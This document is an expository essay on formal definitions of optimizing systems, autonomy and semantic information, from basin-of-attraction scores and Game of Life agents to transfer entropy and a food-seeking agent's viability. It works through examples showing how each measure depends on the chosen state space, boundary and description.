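The rule that halves the numbers 0 to 7 scores 3 bits, because it eventually brings all eight states to a single state. The rule "add 1, and go from 7 back to 0" scores 0, because it keeps returning to every state.

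Another commenter objected that anyone can inflate such a comparison by padding the state space. For example, one can add n dummy bits that affect nothing else and that every step resets to zero. The basin becomes 2ⁿ times as large, because the dummy bits can start with any values, but the target stays the same size, because they always end at zero. The score therefore rises by n bits.

| Rule | No padding | n dummy bits that reset | n dummy bits that keep their values |
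|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number | 3 | 3 + n | 3 |
| Add 1, and go from 7 to 0 | 0 | n | 0 |

The second row shows a worse problem than inflation, because padding gives an arbitrarily high score to a system that converges on nothing. The last column shows that the extra bits raise the score only if they lose their values. Real machines contain many bits that lose their values. For example, a program that clears a gigabyte of scratch memory at every step has 8 billion of them.

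Flint restricts the choice of state space. For a computer running gradient descent, he insists that the configurations are those of the machine's atoms, rather than the possible values of the number it is adjusting. This rules out padding the state space with invented bits. It would also remove the scratch memory's contribution, because clearing a bit physically moves its old value somewhere else. But it also removes the halving rule's 3 bits, which reflect genuine convergence, because a finite reversible system has no attractors at the finest level.

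*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, by the pseudonymous DragonGod, attributes the problem to counting states. Counting fails in an infinite space because a short interval around the square root of two contains as many numbers as the whole positive line. In a finite space, it amounts to assuming that every state is equally likely. DragonGod would use probabilities instead. Suppose that each of 1,000 dummy bits independently starts at zero with probability 0.999. They then all start at zero with probability 0.37, and the padding adds 1.4 bits to the score instead of 1,000.

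Someone still has to supply the probabilities. The obvious source is a record of how often the running system is in each state. A system that has already converged is always in its target, so with these probabilities the dummy bits add nothing, but the halving rule also scores 0.

### The size of a disturbance

Engineers who study power grids have the same problem with a more practical measure called basin stability. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) describes it as a kind of volume of the basin, weighted by how likely each disturbance is. To estimate it, one draws many disturbed states at random, runs the system from each, and counts the fraction that return. Dummy bits that reset don't affect this fraction, because they multiply the number of states inside and outside the basin by the same factor. But the fraction doesn't measure convergence, so the halving rule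 and the "add 1" rule both score 100%.

The fraction also depends on the choice of variable. Flint's program for the square root of two, for example, returns to 1.414 only if the disturbed estimate is positive. If a disturbance replaces the estimate x with a number drawn evenly from −1 to 3, the program returns to 1.414 in 75% of cases. In terms of y = x³, the same range runs from −1 to 27. If the disturbance is drawn evenly from that range of y, the program returns in 27 cases out of 28, or 96%. The program and the range of possible disturbances are the same in both cases, but a distribution that is even in y is not even in x.

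*Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) reviews such measures and reports no consensus on how to choose the region over which to take the volume. Even the list of attractors can depend on this choice. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) notes that the mathematician John Milnor required an attractor's basin to have a positive volume. Applying that test requires first specifying how to measure volume.

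Another approach is to find the smallest disturbance from which a system fails to recover. This requires a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two states. The dynamics doesn't supply one, because it specifies only which state follows which. Suppose that a rule sends the numbers 0 to 3 to 0 and the numbers 4 to 7 to 7, and that the system is at 0. If distance is the difference between two numbers, the smallest disturbance that prevents recovery is 4, more than half the width of the scale. If the numbers are written in binary and distance is the number of digits changed, it is 1, the smallest possible, because 0 is 000 and 4 is 100. The system still recovers from some disturbances that are larger by this metric, such as the change from 000 to 011.

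Physical units have the same effect. A satellite can be a kilometre out of place or a metre per second too fast, and the laws of motion don't determine which disturbance is larger. One could try to derive a metric from the dynamics by using recovery time as the size of a disturbance. But as *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out, recovery time in many smooth systems grows to infinity near the edge of the basin. Under this metric, every such system would recover from every disturbance of finite size.

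A commenter on Flint's essay raised a related worry about off switches. Flipping one is a tiny movement, but it turns a strongly optimizing machine into an inert one. He argued that an interesting measure of a disturbance's size would have to count this as large, which would require already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing.

### Eaters and gliders

These difficulties might come from vague descriptions of physical objects. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar try out Flint's ideas in a world where the microstate and the rule are fully known. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

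A state of the whole grid is a pattern. Nothing in the rule separates an agent from its environment, so Krakovna and Kumar treat both as patterns and combine them. If p is the agent, c the context and m a mask that marks some of the cells, the combined pattern is

c(p) = p wherever the mask is true, and c everywhere else.

Let P be a property, meaning a set of patterns, and C a set of contexts. The agent p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the grid that starts at c(p) reaches a pattern in P at some step. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

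They match several patterns to Flint's examples. A block, a two-by-two square of live cells, stays unchanged and corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider moves diagonally across the grid and corresponds to the satellite, because a collision can send it off course and it doesn't return. An eater corresponds to the ball in a valley, because it destroys gliders that reach it from a suitable direction and ends up alone on the grid.

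Even here, three choices remain. The first is the mask, which by default covers the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide. Suppose the agent is a block, the property is "the block alone on the grid", and the context contains a single live cell that would touch one side of the block. Under the default mask, the border erases the extra cell, so the block is alone from the start. If the mask covers only the block's four cells, the extra cell remains, and the grid is empty four steps later.

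The second is the property. A glider keeps moving, so it never returns to its earlier pattern. But if patterns that differ only by a shift count as the same, it returns every four steps and is robust for that property on an otherwise empty grid. Krakovna and Kumar also note that any agent is robust in every context if the property is simply the set of starting patterns c(p), since the grid satisfies it from the start.

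The third is the range of contexts. The eater is robust if the contexts contain only gliders on the right path, and it may fail if they include gliders on other paths. Only the property or the contexts need to be chosen, because each can be computed from the other. A given property determines the basin, and a given set of contexts determines the smallest property for which the agent is robust. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the property's size, but they consider the number of patterns in the set, the number of live cells in them and the complexity of the set.

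Retargetability has this problem twice. An agent is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the agent gives a pattern that is robust for that goal within the same set of contexts. For example, a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can be turned to fire into any quadrant of the grid. Turning it is a small change if size is measured by complexity, because "rotate by 90 degrees" is a short instruction, but it changes dozens of cells. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict. A Turing machine built in the Game of Life gets a new goal from a new input, so any context that alters the input disrupts the old goal.

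Their most telling example is the empty grid. They first classed it as an optimizing system because a few scattered live cells added to it die, leaving it empty again. They then realized that the same is true of the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify, and they withdrew the example as uninteresting.

The padding objection can be made without inventing any bits. In an empty area of 300 by 300 cells, well away from the pattern, we can mark every third cell in every third row. No cell has more than one marked neighbour, so any marked cells that are alive die at the next step and no other cells come alive. The 10,000 marked cells are dummy bits that reset to zero, and they add 10,000 bits to the score of any pattern elsewhere on the grid.

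A commenter proposed treating parts of the world that don't affect each other as separate optimizing systems. If two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide, they will collide whatever people do on Earth, so the collision need not count as part of a human achievement. This works for the marked cells and for the original dummy bits. It doesn't work for dummy bits that copy the system's state instead of resetting to zero, because the copies are not independent of the system. The halving rule then takes n copied bits to 0 along with the number, and the score rises by n as before.

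### Simpler spaces, natural disturbances and preferences

The commenter who raised the padding objection suggested choosing the state space by Occam's razor, but expected the result to depend on one's prior. Ideally, two observers' scores would differ by no more than a constant, as their algorithmic entropies do. A mild preference for simplicity doesn't stop the padding, because specifying 1,000 dummy bits takes only a short instruction plus about 10 bits for the number 1,000, but raises the score by 1,000 bits. A strict preference for the simplest space stops it, but that space has a single state, in which every system scores 0. The rule therefore also needs a condition on what a description must preserve.

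A second repair is to hold the disturbances fixed instead of the space. Padding then affects the result only if the disturbances reach it. *The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures* (2015) uses this approach to compare two models of a grid, one with an extra voltage variable. The tests disturb the phase and frequency at one node at a time and deliberately leave the voltage alone, so both models face the same disturbances. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the grid responds to voltage disturbances.

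Krakovna and Kumar let disturbances arise inside the world, for example from a glider that will hit the agent some steps later. This excludes disturbances that the world could never produce, such as a jump to a Game of Life pattern that no earlier pattern leads to. But the rule of the game doesn't determine how often gliders turn up. Past experience gives a reasonable estimate for an animal in its usual habitat, but there may be no such record for a new machine or an animal in a new place.

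Several commenters wanted to replace the target set with a utility function that ranks all states. Someone trying to travel as fast as possible, for example, has no target state, only a direction of improvement. Flint replied that any system would fit some ranking, so one would have to restrict the rankings, perhaps to those with a compact description. He is right about any system that never returns to an earlier state, because one can always rank later states higher. But he is wrong about systems that repeat themselves. Under the "add 1" rule, the number eventually comes back to where it started, so no ranking can make every step an improvement.

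A ranking can also keep the padding from changing the score. The score is then the fraction of states that rank at least as high as the final one, expressed in bits. If the ranking prefers smaller numbers and ignores the dummy bits, the halving rule scores 3 bits regardless of how many dummy bits there are, because they multiply the number of good states and the total number of states by the same factor. The target-set version gives the same result if the target is "the number is 0, and the dummy bits are anything". But the padded halving rule sends the dummy bits to zero as reliably as it does the number, so whoever writes the ranking or the target has to decide to ignore them.

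## Autonomy scores when the line between system and environment moves

A satellite corrects its own orbit if its thrusters count as part of the system, but the environment makes the correction if the thrusters fall outside the boundary. Measures of autonomy try to separate the two contributions by calculating how much of a system's next state comes from the system itself. Much of the later work builds on *Autonomy* (2008), by Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost.

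Autonomy seems necessary for having a goal, because a leaf that the wind blows into a gutter wasn't trying to get there. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, describes agents as things that act, perceive and pursue goals, and interprets the 2008 autonomy measure as requiring that the environment not determine the system's next state and that the system's present state influence that next state. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes a proposal that treats more self-predictability as more agency.

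But a system can be autonomous without having a goal. Biehl leaves the definition of goals to later work, and Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* defines actions without requiring them to serve a purpose. The convergence score ranked the halving rule above the rule "add 1, and go from 7 back to 0", but the autonomy score reverses that order. The add-1 rule cycles like a clock. With all eight states equally likely, its present state shares 3 bits with the next one at every step, which is a perfect score. The halving rule shares 0 bits once it has reached its goal and settled at 0, because a constant has no entropy to share.

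### Two scores and a causal version

Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state, and E the environment's present state. The plain score is the mutual information between successive system states, and the conditioned score is the same quantity for someone who already knows the environment:

A* = I(S′; S),  A = I(S′; S | E).

One can also condition on several past steps of the environment. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the conditioned score when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't act jointly. They recommend the plain score when the system fully controls its environment, because conditioning would then subtract the system's own influence. When the system and environment influence each other, observation alone doesn't show which one caused a correlation. If the mechanism is known, Bertschinger and colleagues use a causal version of the score, calculated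 from the probabilities that result when someone sets the states from outside.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, show that the two scores come from splitting the same total in different ways:

I(S′; S, E) = A* + T(E → S) = A + I(S′; E).

The total is the information that the system and environment together provide about the system's next state. The plain score counts all the information in the system's own current state, and the remainder is the transfer entropy T(E → S), which is attributed to the environment. The conditioned score counts only the information that the system's current state adds once the environment's state is known.

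### A toggle and a copier

Two one-bit systems show how much this matters. The first is a toggle whose environment flips a fair coin at every step. The toggle changes its state if the coin shows 1 and keeps it if the coin shows 0, so its next state is the exclusive-or of its present state and the coin, which is 1 when the two differ. The second is a copier, whose next state is the present state of a clock that alternates between 0 and 1. The toggle and the clock are each equally likely to start at 0 or 1.

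The toggle's present state alone doesn't help predict its next one, because whether it changes depends on the coin. Once the coin's outcome is known, the present state determines the next. The copier always shows the clock's previous state, so it alternates as the clock does. Its present state therefore predicts its next one perfectly, but adds no information once the clock's state is known.

| | Toggle | Copier |
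|---|---|---|
| Plain score, A* | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Transfer entropy from the environment | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Conditioned score, A | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information from the environment alone, I(S′; E) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Total | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two scores rank the systems in opposite orders. Krakauer and colleagues explain such cases by dividing the total into four parts: information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, shared information that either one supplies, and complementary information that only the two together supply. The plain score is the system's unique information plus the shared information, and the conditioned score is the system's unique information plus the complementary information. Researchers disagree about how to calculate the parts in general, but here the table determines them because none can be negative. The toggle's bit is entirely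 complementary and the copier's is entirely shared, so neither system has any unique information.

Krakauer and colleagues call the plain score organismal individuality and the conditioned score colonial individuality. By those definitions the copier is an organism and the toggle is a colony, but one bit is little basis for either label.

The causal version helps with the copier. If someone sets the copier's state at random, its next state still follows the clock, so its plain score drops from 1 bit to 0 and matches the conditioned score. The causal version doesn't help with the toggle, which still scores 0 or 1 bit depending on whether one conditions on the coin. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that when system and environment act jointly, one can't attribute the effect to either alone.

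The toggle's conditioned score also depends on how it starts. If it always starts at 0 and the observer has seen every coin flip since, the number of 1s determines its present state, and the score falls to 0. If its starting state is random, the score stays at 1 bit no matter how many flips the observer has seen.

### Moving the line

If the boundary encloses both the copier and the clock, the system alternates between 01 and 10, so it has 1 bit of entropy and each state determines the next. The plain and conditioned scores are the same because there is no environment left to condition on. The system can also be the clock alone, with the copier as its environment.

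| Inside the boundary | Plain | Conditioned | Conditioned, causal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier and clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clock's conditioned score is zero because the copier's present state matches the clock's next one. Both parts then score zero, although the whole system scores 1 bit. A recording can't show which part is copying the other, since both alternate in opposite phase. Only the causal version of the score identifies the clock as the part that runs itself.

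The toggle also gets 1 bit on both scores when its coin is included in the system. The toggle and coin together have 2 bits of entropy, but their present state predicts only the toggle's next state, not the next coin flip. The two scores ranked the systems in opposite orders with the narrower boundaries, but the systems tie on both scores with the wider ones.

Krakauer and colleagues prove that adding variables to the system never lowers either score. This is a problem for using the scores to choose the boundary, because the largest system always scores highest, though smaller ones may tie with it. A lesser problem is the number of boundaries to search. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is over a billion for 30 variables.

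The 2014 version of their paper proposed enlarging the system until adding another variable no longer improves prediction. But two clocks that never interact score 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so this rule would merge them into one individual. The 2020 version acknowledges that the scores can't locate precise boundaries without a penalty for size, but it doesn't supply one. Its stated aim is to offer different views of individuality rather than to find the best division. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the idea to groups of species, requires that any addition to an individual make it less predictable. The plain score can't satisfy that condition, because no addition ever lowers it.

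Bertschinger and colleagues took the boundary as given and tried their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life and a 1974 model of autopoiesis, or self-production. In a 2009 summary, also titled *Autonomy*, Bertschinger reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. This fits the toggle, whose one bit stores its last state. In the 2008 paper, the group wrote that its analysis revealed subtleties in the "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had put this more strongly in an earlier working paper, writing that their results "question" the distinction.

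A glider's autonomy score depends on whether the boundary moves with it. The glider passes through four shapes in a fixed order and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Suppose all four are equally likely at the start. If the boundary travels with the glider, the present shape determines the next one, and the score is 2 bits. If the boundary is fixed around a block of five by five cells, the glider has left after about 20 steps. The cells in the block are then always dead and the score is 0, even though the glider is still intact a few cells away.

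Biehl also objects to fixed variables because the same region may contain an agent in one run of a world and none in another. No list of variables can therefore be the agent in every run. Biehl and Polani instead treat an entity as a pattern across space and time, made up of particular values of particular cells at particular steps. This works for gliders, but Biehl and Polani's definitions of action and perception apply only once someone has specified which patterns count as entities.

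### Autonomy in evolved automata

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many such measures on small artificial agents whose wiring is fully known. Each agent had a network of simple logic gates with four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units. Simulated evolution selected agents for following a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest task, the two symbols had fixed meanings. In a harder task, their meanings changed from trial to trial, so agents had to learn which symbol meant left and remember it. A third task had four symbols with changing meanings.

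Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times for each task and kept one agent from the last generation of each run. The comparison covers the 97 agents that completed every training path (50, 31 and 16 in the three tasks). They solved the same problems with different networks, some with loops between units and some without, so the study could separate an agent's behavior from the mechanism that produces it.

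The conditioned score used the last four sensor readings in place of the environment. It was close to 0 bits in the easiest task and about 1 bit in the other two, and it varied very little among agents on the same task. Albantakis suggests that this bit is the memory of what the symbols mean, and that it might vanish if one conditioned on more sensor readings, as it does for the toggle with a known start. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. The plain score correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of the agent's states. This is unsurprising for deterministic machines, because when the previous state fully determines the next one, the next state shares all of its entropy with the previous state.

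The causal version of the conditioned score varied considerably among agents on the same task, and its correlation with the observed version was 0.70. Another causal measure, the share of an agent's movements that its hidden units directly caused, did not correlate with any of the other autonomy measures. For one measure of complexity, based on how well a record of activity compresses, the order of the three tasks reversed when Albantakis put the agents into every possible state instead of recording them as they performed the tasks.

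She concludes that the observed conditioned score mostly reflects the task while the causal scores reflect the implementation, and she sees little reason to prefer observation when the mechanism is known. Her view is reasonable if autonomy is a property of mechanisms, but it is less helpful for goal-directedness, because two agents that follow every path equally well can get very different causal scores.

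### Missing variables and skipped steps

If the record leaves out the environment, researchers can compute only the plain score. Leaving out the clock therefore raises the copier's measured autonomy from 0 bits to 1, and leaving out the coin lowers the toggle's from 1 bit to 0. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) describes a related measure that compares predictions from a variable's own past with predictions from the past of external variables. This measure also depends on which external variables the researcher includes.

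Transfer entropy has the same weakness. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) give an example with two independent series of coin flips and a third series that is the exclusive-or of their previous values. The transfer entropy from one coin to the third series is 0 bits if the other coin is left out of the record, but 1 bit if the other coin is included and its past is conditioned on. Omitting a variable can also create an apparent direct link. If X influences Y only through Z, the transfer entropy from X to Y is positive over a long enough past, but it disappears when one conditions on Z.

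A missing variable can even reverse the direction of the transfer entropy. In the earlier example, a heater usually follows a sensor's random reading one minute later, and the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from sensor to heater and 0 bits back. Suppose the sensor's reading is unavailable and the observer instead uses a log that shows each reading two minutes late. The heater responds to each reading before the log shows it, so the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from heater to log and 0 bits back.

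Slow sampling can do the same without any missing variable. Suppose one lamp repeats a pattern of three coin flips, one per minute, and a second lamp copies it one minute later. With one step of history, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from the first lamp to the second and 0 bits back. An observer who samples every two minutes finds 0 bits from the first lamp to the second and 1 bit back. Because the pattern repeats every three minutes, the first lamp's state two minutes from now will match its state one minute ago, which the second lamp shows now. With three steps of history, each lamp's own past determines its next state, so the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions at either sampling rate.

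The criticism by James and colleagues applies even when the data are complete. In their other example, the toggle and its coin, nothing is missing and the transfer entropy from coin to toggle is 1 bit, yet they deny that a bit flows from the coin. Neither the coin's past nor the toggle's own past predicts anything about the toggle by itself, so crediting the bit to either one is arbitrary. In their view, the mistake is to treat conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on one source removes the information it shares with the other, but it also adds the information that only the two together supply. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to calling it a flow. The same objection applies to the conditioned autonomy score, which assigns the same bit to the toggle.

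Transfer entropy grows without limit at finer resolution in many systems besides Schreiber's simulation. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that it is infinite in a wide class of deterministic systems with continuous states, so it can show only whether information flows, not how much. They propose recording the states on a grid. One example is the rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by d and keeps the fractional part. If all starting values are equally likely, a grid of N cells gives log₂(N/d) bits between one state and the next. With 300 cells, this is 7.2 bits for d = 2 and 4.9 bits for d = 10. The lower score for d = 10 is correct, because that rule loses more detail. But on a grid of 3,000 cells the d = 10 rule scores 8.2 bits, more than the d = 2 rule scores with 300 cells, so comparisons are meaningful only on a shared grid.

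With noise, the values stay finite. According to *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015), the mutual information between successive states of a noisy system also doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the system's state. This invariance is an advantage over basin stability, which changed when x became x³, but it doesn't cover changes of variable that mix the system with its environment.

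### Setting states by hand

Interventions remove many of these errors. Switching the heater by hand shows that it doesn't affect the delayed log, and switching the second lamp shows that it doesn't affect the first. But James and colleagues suspect that an intervention-based measure of information flow, by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, also fails to separate joint influences from individual ones. The toggle example supports their suspicion, since setting the coin by hand still doesn't let us assign the bit to either side.

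Causal scores also need more input than observed ones. Albantakis notes that they require the probability of every next state from every present state. Her agents with four sensors have at most 11 binary units, and so at most 2,048 states. A computer can easily go through that many, but nobody can do the same for an animal. The analyst must also decide how often to set each state. Bertschinger and colleagues set states as often as they normally occur, whereas Albantakis sets them all equally often. For a bit that keeps its value and starts at 1 in one case out of ten, their convention gives 0.47 bits and hers gives 1 bit.

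The choice of variables remains too. The copier and the clock have states S and E, and their rule is S′ = E and E′ = 1 − E. Now replace E with a variable D that is 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree. S and D together identify the same four states as S and E, and the rule becomes

S′ = S xor D,  D′ = 1,

where "xor" stands for exclusive-or. If D counts as the environment, setting S by hand while holding D fixed always changes S′, and the copier's causal conditioned score is 1 bit. With E as the environment it was 0. The reason is that nobody can change S and keep D the same without also changing the clock.

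The transition table has the same four states and the same successors in both descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer S and E to the description that uses D. An engineer who knows the hardware does have a good reason, because the copier and the clock are separate parts, whereas D is only a comparison between them.

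## A food-seeking agent scored by its survival

An autonomy score counts all the information that a system's present state gives about its next one, whether or not that information makes a difference to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count only the information about the environment that affects whether a system continues to exist. They call this semantic information because they take it to be meaningful to the system itself. They suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information.

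### Scrambling what a system knows

The definition starts with a system boundary, a timescale τ and a joint probability distribution over the starting states of the system and its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then define viability, the system's degree of existence at time τ, as negative entropy:

V = −H(X_τ),

where X_τ is the system's state at that time. Viability is at most 0, and it falls as the state becomes more uncertain. They chose entropy because living arrangements are rare. By one estimate they cite, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as arrangements that make a living cell. If the entropy is high, little of the probability can fall on so small a set. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can have low entropy and be in the wrong states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have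 low entropy, so a system can keep its viability without keeping its identity.

The next step is to run the system twice. The first run uses the actual starting distribution. The second gives the system and the environment the same probabilities as before but makes them independent, which destroys whatever the system knew. The value of the information is the viability it preserves:

ΔV = H(X_τ after scrambling) − H(X_τ in the actual run).

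Swapping rocks between fields doesn't change how many have crumbled a year later, so a rock's information about its field contributes almost nothing to its survival. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean for an hour. But a bird that remembers where it hid its food will probably starve if it is moved to another forest.

Scrambling all the information doesn't show which bits affected viability, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only part of it, by coarse-graining the environment. The system can no longer distinguish environment states in the same group, and its own state is drawn at random from those that originally occurred with any state in that group. They define semantic information as the smallest amount of mutual information that a coarse-graining can leave without changing viability. In a second version, they scramble the information that flows from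 the environment to the system during the run, measured by transfer entropy, instead of the information the system has at the start.

### Five places for food

Their example is an agent on a row of five places, with food at one of them. The agent starts in the middle with a target, which in the actual run is always the food's location. It eats food at its own place or an adjacent one, and otherwise moves towards its target. It dies if it hasn't eaten after five steps. τ is also five steps.

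Since the food is equally likely to be at any place, the agent starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But food at 2, 3 or 4 is within reach from the start, so the agent has no use for the differences between those places. The best coarse-graining merges them and leaves 1 and 5 separate. The three groups have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the remaining information is

2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) = 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits.

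This is the semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its ratio to the total the semantic efficiency, which is about 0.6 here. If 1 were also merged with the middle group, some agents would die, because an agent with food at 1 might get 4 as its target.

The most attractive part of the theory is that the grouping follows from how the agent moves and eats, so nobody has to decide beforehand which food locations count as the same. But the grouping also depends on which kinds of scrambling the theory allows. Suppose the agent gets only a hint, "left" or "right", which is correct if the food is at either end and a coin flip if it is in one of the middle three places. Every agent still survives, and the hint shares just 0.4 bits with the food's location. Merging locations can't produce this hint, so the theory excludes it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim that their way of scrambling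 is the single best one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert report that the agent's information raises its viability by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit of information it has. They also test an agent that moves away from food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the information lowers its viability by 13.7 bits. If the amount of semantic information measures agency, the two agents have equal agency. They leave open whether to measure agency by this amount or by the information's value.

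LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil construct a similar pair in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026). Two controllers must match an unpredictable signal, and both have error rates of 10% in the sensor, 5% in the internal state and 10% in the output. One controller takes the corrective action and the other takes the opposite action. Every information score in the study is identical for the two, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%.

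### Counting the ways of being dead

The 22.1 bits depend heavily on how one describes death. The agent's location, target and level of hunger define a macrostate, and each macrostate contains many microstates. If Z is the microstate and X the macrostate, the total entropy is

H(Z) = H(X) + Σ p(x) H(Z | X = x).

The first term is the entropy between macrostates and the second is the average entropy within them. Because there are many more ways of being dead than alive, Kolchinsky and Wolpert set the entropy within each living macrostate to 0 bits and the entropy within the dead macrostate to 100 bits, a value they chose by hand.

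The figures below come from applying the paper's rules by hand, treating death as one macrostate and assuming that food never spoils. The paper does not report them. Uninformed agents starve in 6 of the 25 combinations of food and target, or 24% of the time.

| Viability after five steps | Death has 100 bits inside | Death has 0 bits inside |
|---|---|---|
| Certain survival in one known state | 0 | 0 |
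| Certain death | −100 | 0 |
| Informed agents, all alive | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Uninformed agents, 24% dead | −27.07 | −3.07 |
| Gain from information | 24.75 | 0.75 |

The published gain is a little lower, probably because food in the full model sometimes spoils before an informed agent reaches it.

If death has no internal entropy, certain death scores as well as certain survival at a known place. It scores better than the informed agents, who are all alive but could be in any of five states, so killing them all would raise their viability from −2.32 bits to 0. Each bit of entropy within death adds 0.24 bits to the gain from information, so using the *E. coli* estimate would raise that gain to about 11 million bits. The semantic information is 1.37 bits in both columns, because in both the same coarse-graining is the smallest that leaves viability unchanged.

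For a real organism, the entropy of death is a physical quantity that nobody chooses. But the model assumes that a body spreads over all the arrangements open to it the instant it dies, and a real body takes time to do so. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, warn against equating death with thermal equilibrium, because an organism stops functioning long before its remains reach equilibrium. They treat death as an event that removes the agent's variables from the model. Measuring viability as negative entropy doesn't work well with that treatment, because a system with no variables has no uncertainty and would get the highest possible viability.

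Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention that viability could be defined more simply as the probability that the system is in a set of viable states. Certain death then scores 0 and certain survival scores 1, regardless of the entropy of either. The observer has to list the viable states, which is easy for the food-seeking agent but extremely hard for a bacterium.

### Searching for the best description

Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that scientists normally choose the boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution. To make these choices more objective, they propose picking the ones that maximize a measure of semantic information, which they hope could detect agents automatically. Theories of causal emergence similarly use the scale at which some measure of causal dependence is highest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert didn't try their proposal, but it is easy to test on the food-seeking agent, using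 the same simplified rules as in the table and 100 bits for death.

The value of the information is 1.3 bits after four steps, when no agent has starved, 24.75 bits after five, and 23.6 bits after six. After seven steps it is zero, because there was only one meal and even the informed agents are dead. The value therefore peaks when the uninformed agents start to die, which is a fairly sensible time to measure how the information affects survival.

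Maximizing over starting distributions can favour systems that already have what they need over systems that seek it. Suppose the food is at 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability, and each agent starts at the food's location with that location as its target. Every agent eats at once and stays where it is. Scrambling then separates two thirds of the agents from their food, and since their targets are their own locations, they stay still and starve. The gain is about 66.5 bits, far more than for the agents that had to find their food.

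The highest-scoring boundary depends on what else is in the world. If the boundary encloses the food as well as the agent, there is no environment left to have information about, so the score is 0. This is an advantage over the autonomy scores, which never fall when the system grows. But choosing the boundary with the highest score would still merge two food-seeking agents in separate worlds into one system, as the autonomy scores did with two unconnected clocks, because the amount and the value of the agents' information both add.

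Moving a memory inside the system's boundary can also inflate the value of information. Suppose two switches, one inside the system and one outside, always start in the same random position. If they differ, a machine fills a blank 1,000-bit memory with random bits. With the memory outside the boundary, the information that the switches share has no value to the system. With the memory inside, its value is about 501 bits, and this grows without limit as the memory gets larger. The amount of semantic information, however, is only 1 bit regardless of the memory's size.

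The maximum is also hard to compute. Even for one fixed description, an exhaustive search for the amount of semantic information has to try every way of grouping the environment's states. There are 52 ways to group five food locations, but over 50 trillion ways to group 20 states. Finding the maximum also requires searching over all the possible boundaries and timescales, and over a continuous range of starting distributions. The food-seeking agent and its environment have 1,080 joint states, so even in this toy model a starting distribution has 1,079 free probabilities.

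LuValle and colleagues suggest drawing several plausible boundaries around parts of the same mechanism and checking whether the results agree, instead of looking for a maximum. They haven't run this test, and they warn that an inert system would pass it easily because it fails to respond no matter where one draws the boundary. They add that anyone who uses data to select a boundary has to evaluate it on other data.

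### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a more realistic forager. The forager moves across a square 100 units wide that holds about 1,000 items of food, each worth a tenth of a full tank of fuel. It detects food within 4 units, turns towards it and collects any within 1 unit. Viability here is the forager's average lifetime rather than negative entropy.

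Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. At noise level η, the forager's heading is wrong by a random angle of up to 180η degrees on either side, and each detection gives it log₂(1/η) bits about the food's direction. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels. Average lifetime stayed nearly constant until the noise reached about 0.08, and then dropped steeply. They call this point the semantic threshold, and it follows from simple geometry. Food at the edge of the sensor's range is 4 units away, and a heading that is wrong by no more than 14.5 degrees still brings the forager within 1 unit of it. This takes

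log₂(180/14.5) = 3.6 bits.

The threshold was the same at all six speeds tested and for four ways of wandering between meals. It depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it is more a property of the forager's body than of its strategy.

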